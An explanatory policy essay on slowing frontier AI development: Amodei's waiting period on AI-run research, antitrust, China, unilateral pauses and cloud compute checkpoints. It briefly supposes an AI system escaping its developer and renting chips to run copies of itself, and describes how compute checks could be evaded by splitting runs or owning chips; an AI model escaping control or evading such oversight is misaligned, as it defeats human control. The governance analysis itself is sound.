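The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed on 29 September, does not limit how fast they train new models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

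Amodei's second essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-run research, and pacing. Under the pacing principle, a government agency could block a developer from training or deploying a model that crosses a capability threshold unless safety and security had improved to match.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests several tests for whether a model has reached a threshold, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It has not said where the thresholds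 should be or how a developer would pass the check, so it is hard to tell whether these rules would slow anyone down.

### A speed limit on AI-run research

The most concrete proposal is Amodei's speed limit, which is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment.

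Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the loss of control, waiting 14 days for each gives humanity 84 more days. He calls even this optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during each wait.

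In practice, researchers would go on working with the previous model. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, the time lost is:

time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *k*)

If a new model makes research 30 per cent faster, waiting 14 days to use it delays research by about 3 days, and six such waits delay it by 19 days rather than 84. If the model makes research ten times as fast, each wait causes a delay of almost 13 days. The rule therefore slows a developer only a little at present and would slow it more as self-improvement becomes stronger, which is sensible for a speed limit. But it only delays each step. Its main value is the time it gives researchers to study a model before that model helps to build its successor, and two weeks is short for that, given that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities took two months to find.

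### Antitrust law

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact between developers to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. He asked for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

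The risk has already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The argument has an obvious weakness, because companies are generally allowed to reach the same decision separately, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed an essay that Amodei published openly. But even a weak case can make a company's lawyers nervous about meeting competitors.

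Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use it to tell companies which exchanges are legally safe, such as sharing test methods or incident reports. Guidance would offer less reassurance to companies that wanted to agree on how fast to train.

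Antitrust law is an obstacle mainly to private agreements between companies on speed, which are also the quickest option to arrange. OpenAI paused and Anthropic delayed without an agreement, and each could publish what it was doing for the other to see. If Congress imposed Amodei's waiting period, companies would have to follow it by law and wouldn't need an agreement.

### Checking what rivals are doing

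In the models of pacing described earlier, cooperation breaks down when firms learn too slowly that a rival has resumed racing. Developers keep their best AI models for internal use, so release dates reveal little about their pace. An embedded evaluator who sees the training runs could report a breach within days. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed shows that outsiders with good access can measure the speed of progress, which a pacing agreement would limit.

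Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, evaluators who work by invitation have no legal authority, and the company sets the terms of their access and can end it. They also see only what the company has connected to the systems they can enter. A developer that wanted to cheat could move the work to a cluster the evaluators did not know about, although it would have to hide many engineers and a very large bill.

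Common measures of progress would help too. OpenAI has published how its perplexity scores changed over time so that others can judge its rate of progress. But if a threshold depended on one such score, a developer would have reason to make progress in ways the score did not capture. For example, perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, while much of the recent gain in ability has come from reinforcement learning.

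### China and other developers outside an agreement

Any developer that stays outside an agreement gains on those inside it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made this argument on the day of Amodei's first essay, saying that slowing down lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

Amodei accepts part of the argument. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because slowing further would let Chinese developers pull ahead. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, while in the tests described earlier, the best Chinese open-weight models were about 4 to 8 months behind. He also wants tighter chip export controls to protect the lead.

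How much of that lead would safety rules use up? Some rules take compute away from capability research. If the compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that gives up a share *s* of its compute is behind by:

years lost = log(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ log 5

The table gives this figure for three shares and shows how much a developer loses by waiting before using a new model for research, assuming that progress increases in proportion to compute.

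| Rule | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 1% of compute goes to safety | 2 days, once |
| 10% of compute goes to safety | 24 days, once |
| 25% of compute goes to safety | 65 days, once |
| 60- to 90-day wait, new model makes research 30% faster | 14–21 days per model |
| 60- to 90-day wait, new model makes research twice as fast | 30–45 days per model |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Up to 42 days, once |

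A developer that gave up a tenth of its compute, waited 90 days before using one new model that was 30 per cent faster, and delayed one pretraining run by six weeks would lose about 87 days. That is less than even a four-month lead over Chinese developers, so competition with China is a weak argument against moderate rules, at least for the first model or two. But the same delay would easily knock a developer out of first place among American companies, where one lead in November lasted about a week. A company thinking of slowing down alone therefore has more reason to worry about American rivals than Chinese ones.

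The argument against a long slowdown is much stronger. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he estimates that the lead rarely allows more than 6 to 12 months. The rest of the time has to come from his third step, an understanding with China, or from keeping Chinese developers further behind. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help prevent a misunderstanding but would not limit either side's AI training.

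If the leaders slowed down, followers might slow somewhat too, even without an agreement, because they copy the leaders' ideas and learn from their models' answers. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up once the leader has stopped. Amodei's limit may therefore be too strict. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. How long a slowdown could last depends on how much of China's progress relies on American work, which neither of them can say.

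### Whether stopping alone makes sense

In November the argument turned to what one company should do if the others won't slow down with it. Some critics want developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander opposed this. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the developers most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he wants to keep open what he calls plan C, in which the more careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then use the lead to make it safe before releasing it.

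In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) similarly argues that delays and extra monitoring cost money, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. He also argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that plan C amounts to the same thing as a plain ambition to dominate, because in both cases people who think they are the good ones hurry to build something dangerous before the bad ones do. A rival that also thinks it is the good one will reason the same way, so the plan creates the race it is supposed to win. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also rejects Alexander's case, though he thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller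 than they look.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, unless it influenced other developers. Suppose the chance would be 95 per cent if everyone stopped. Stopping for good is then worthwhile only if the others are more than 57 per cent likely to follow, which seems a very optimistic estimate.

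A temporary pause can be worthwhile even if others are much less likely to follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Suppose that the chance of a good outcome rises from 80 to 95 per cent if others follow, and falls only to 78 per cent if they don't, because the company loses a few weeks. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that others will follow is above about 12 per cent. The 95 and 78 per cent are invented, but the drop in the required chance from 57 to 12 per cent shows how much depends on whether the company can start again.

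Irving sees a practical problem with his own proposal. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had slowed down, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Anthropic's delay avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic will extend it if, in January, it is dissatisfied with its own progress on safety. This approach is easier to carry out, but it gives competitors no particular reason to slow down too.

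### Do the calls protect the leaders?

Many people doubt that the companies mean what they say. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the appeals serve established companies. Tian Feng's complaint about kicking away the ladder, in China's state-run Global Times, concerned distillation but reflected the same suspicion.

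Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts with no stake in these companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere leaders can still propose rules that happen to suit their own companies and harm competitors.

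By Sacks's test, the companies did fairly well. OpenAI stopped its most important training eight days after his challenge, though an incident forced it to, and Anthropic delayed its next model without an incident. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although its revenue was below target, which is another reason to wait. The sacrifices were small compared with the demands. Anthropic waits 14 days but wants the law to require 60 to 90, and it will not adopt the longer wait alone.

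The proposed audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's money. If they cost $5 million a year, a start-up that has raised $650 million would spend almost 1 per cent of that money on them each year, while Anthropic spends $5 million on compute and infrastructure in about an hour. A shared limit on the speed of development would also tend to keep today's leaders in front.

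A waiting period does the opposite, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and lets developers behind them catch up. Amodei also says that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company looking for shelter would probably oppose both policies.

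## Cloud companies as a checkpoint on large training runs

Any limit on speed, whether companies agree on it or a government imposes it, depends on somebody noticing when a developer breaks it. Renting chips lets more developers compete, but it also makes their large training runs easier to detect and stop, because the cloud company knows how many chips each developer uses, bills for every hour and can switch them off. A developer that owns its chips can start a large run without telling anyone.

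Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check who their largest customers are, as banks do. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggested that cloud companies could also check some of what these customers do and cut off those that break the rules. Microsoft, which would have to carry out such checks, had already called for them.

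### From the first order to the off switch

The provider would first find out who the customer is. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a customer that wanted enough compute for a frontier model would have to name its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, explain what the compute was for, and say whether it planned to sublet any. The provider would check the answers against official registers and sanctions lists. These checks would also make it harder for an AI system that had escaped its developer to rent chips and run copies of itself.

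Next, the provider would track the customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they run and their speed, figures it already has for billing. Customers can lie about their names, but Heim and colleagues think altering the billing data would be very difficult or impossible.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and a customer runs 10,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, the warnings come after 145 and 231 days, and the customer reaches the threshold after 289. With 100,000 chips, the second warning comes only six days before the threshold. But the provider would usually know much sooner, because an order of that size takes months of negotiation with its sales staff.

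Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer is training a model or serving users. Heim and colleagues think that providers could usually tell large pretraining runs from inference by the chips' power use and the traffic between them, without looking at the customer's code or data. Reinforcement learning, which developers rely on far more now than when Heim and colleagues published their paper, may be harder to recognise because much of it is inference.

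If the customer is training a model above the threshold, the provider could report the run to the government or refuse to supply the compute until the developer has the necessary approval. The provider can't see which tests the developer has run, so it would not judge the model's safety itself. Under the law that Amodei proposes, for example, the provider could enforce an agency's decision to block a training run. It could reduce the customer's compute, stop one job or close the account. A government has no such control over chips once it has let a company buy them.

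Billing records could also help to verify a pause, because a developer can't hide a rented cluster from the company that rents it out. Large developers use several suppliers, so someone would have to combine the suppliers' records.

### The law in December 2026

Little of this scheme is law. The closest attempt was a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the reports, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed in 2021.

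California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have created a similar duty that also covered American customers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer that bought enough compute to train a very large model, and be able to shut down that customer's computing. The governor vetoed the bill. The AI safety act that California passed a year later puts its duties on developers, not cloud companies.

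Rules on renting to Chinese companies have gone further. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of US export controls, decided in 2009 that the controls did not cover providing cloud compute, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore go to another country to rent chips that it was not allowed to buy.

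A new BIS rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, even if the chips' owner starts serving such customers only after buying the chips.

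"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That many chips could perform about 10^25 operations in a year, and in five months could perform as many as were used to train DeepSeek's R1.

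MiniMax, which rents all its research compute, spent enough to rent about 5,900 H100s all year at $2.74 an hour each. To stay below the limit, it would have to split them across eight separate data centres. The rule adds together data centres that work as one, so splitting the chips up would make a large training run very difficult.

Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. They must also carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns and controls their customers, according to the rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule took effect before public comment, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so details such as the limit could still change.

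John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). In June he had helped introduce a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. IANS (2026) reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* that the bill would allow but not require cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse.

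Egan and Heim had argued against a complete ban on renting computing power to China. They thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere, where the United States would see less. A licence requirement leaves room for some supervised renting, but it will be close to a ban if BIS refuses most applications.

The table compares these measures with laws that set compute thresholds for developers.

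| Measure | Applies above | Who has the main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification rule | Any use by foreign customers, with reports on very large training runs | Cloud companies | Proposed January 2024; Trump revoked the order behind the reports in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Enough compute to train a very large model | Developers and cluster operators | Vetoed in 2024 |
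| US remote-access rule | About 760 H100s for companies from China and other embargoed countries | Chip exporters and data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | No threshold | Nobody, as reporting is voluntary | Introduced in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developers | In force, with duties since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10^26 operations | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
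| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Developers | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU's act, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer itself calculates how much computing power the training used. None of these measures requires a cloud company to check that figure, or to ask an American start-up why it wants to rent 30,000 chips.

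BIS has also dropped its much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on the parameters of some closed models. The agency stopped enforcing it in May 2025, and the November rule formally repealed most of it. A form of customer check survives in a rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), which makes licences conditional on buyers screening for unauthorised remote users.

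### Thresholds go out of date

A fixed threshold catches less every year as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, which is the central estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 5 × 10^23 in three years. At current rental prices, the run's cost would drop from $190 million to less than $1 million.

The threshold in California and New York would already miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Anthropic says used fewer than 10^26 operations each. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used too little computing power to reach even the EU's lower threshold.

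Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly, but whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch whoever is closest to powerful AI, the threshold can rise as the leaders use more compute. Stopping a known danger from spreading, such as a model that helps people make a pathogen, would require lowering it, and within a few years it would cover thousands of ordinary customers. A cloud checkpoint is much better suited to watching the leaders.

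Cloud companies could also measure all the research compute on a customer's account, which the laws on developers overlook. Based on the share of research compute that Denain and Wu found goes to final training runs, a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations uses roughly 2 to 5 × 10^26 on research altogether. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover this developer if it applied to the account's total research compute, but not if it applied to a single model.

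### Who could get around it

The largest gap in the scheme is developers that use their own or a parent company's chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, they had 52 per cent of the compute used by the five largest Western developers at the end of 2025. Both papers suggest applying the scheme to compute that companies use internally, but each company would then be reporting on itself.

A developer that rents computing power could split its work among several providers, much as some bank customers in the United States make several smaller cash transactions because banks must report those above $10,000. Splitting a pretraining run is harder than splitting experiments, because few providers have enough linked chips. Providers could find such customers by comparing records, but because they are competitors, Egan and Heim recommend that the government first publish guidance on what antitrust law lets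 them share.

Customers could also move to providers in countries without such checks. The United States has some power to prevent this because it controls exports of the best chips. Heim and colleagues suggest supplying these chips only to countries that adopt similar checks, and the November rule already applies to data centres abroad through chip exports. This power will weaken if other countries learn to make equally good chips.

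The providers' own interests may be the hardest problem. Cloud companies earn billions from their largest customers and own shares in some of them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A provider with its own AI models also has an incentive to use the checks to delay a rival or learn about its plans.

Banking history suggests that rules alone won't overcome these incentives. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the requirement and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. For cloud companies, the two papers propose spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, penalties and possibly licences.

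### Customers' secrets

A regulator might want to know which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Today a cloud provider can find this out only by reading the customer's code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Some chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested this method in commercial use.

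A government could also use the same access to spy on foreign customers. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. In 2022, the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. If the provider's routine reports covered only a customer's identity and total compute, they would reveal much less, but a rival could still infer from the total when to expect the customer's next model.

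### Small customers and wider access

Egan and Heim expect low costs because only a handful of customers would be above the threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about a fourteenth of the computing power in the EU's threshold, so most universities and start-ups would not be affected. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, covered every foreign customer, including someone renting a single chip. Checks on that scale can be very expensive. Financial companies in the United States, for example, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

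Some harmless customers would still suffer. Egan and Heim suggest treating senior managers' ties to research institutions in a "country of concern" as a warning sign, which could describe a start-up founded by Chinese academics. A provider might find it cheaper to turn such a customer away than to investigate. The fixed costs would also be harder for small cloud companies to bear than for Amazon or Microsoft, and start-ups would lose if the small companies left the market.

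There is a good case for giving more people access to compute. A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and in a shortage they can decide whose research goes ahead. Outside researchers who can't afford to train or run large models have to rely on developers' claims about how safe those models are. Wider access would let more of them check those claims and look for dangers that the developers missed. The main argument against wider access, that each new rival adds to the danger, applies to developers near the frontier and not to a university with a few hundred chips.

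Public compute programmes can widen access without funding another competitor, because they choose projects by purpose. The United States began piloting its National AI Research Resource in 2024, the EU gives researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers, and California's 2025 act includes plans for a public cloud called CalCompute. Applicants usually have to describe their research, so public programmes learn more about their users' aims than commercial providers do and can favour safety work.

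These programmes are small by the industry's standards. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the largest public machines for AI research, has 5,448 Nvidia chips similar to the H100. A project using all of them for 100 days could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That is enough for serious research on smaller models, but researchers who want to study a frontier model would still need access from its developer.
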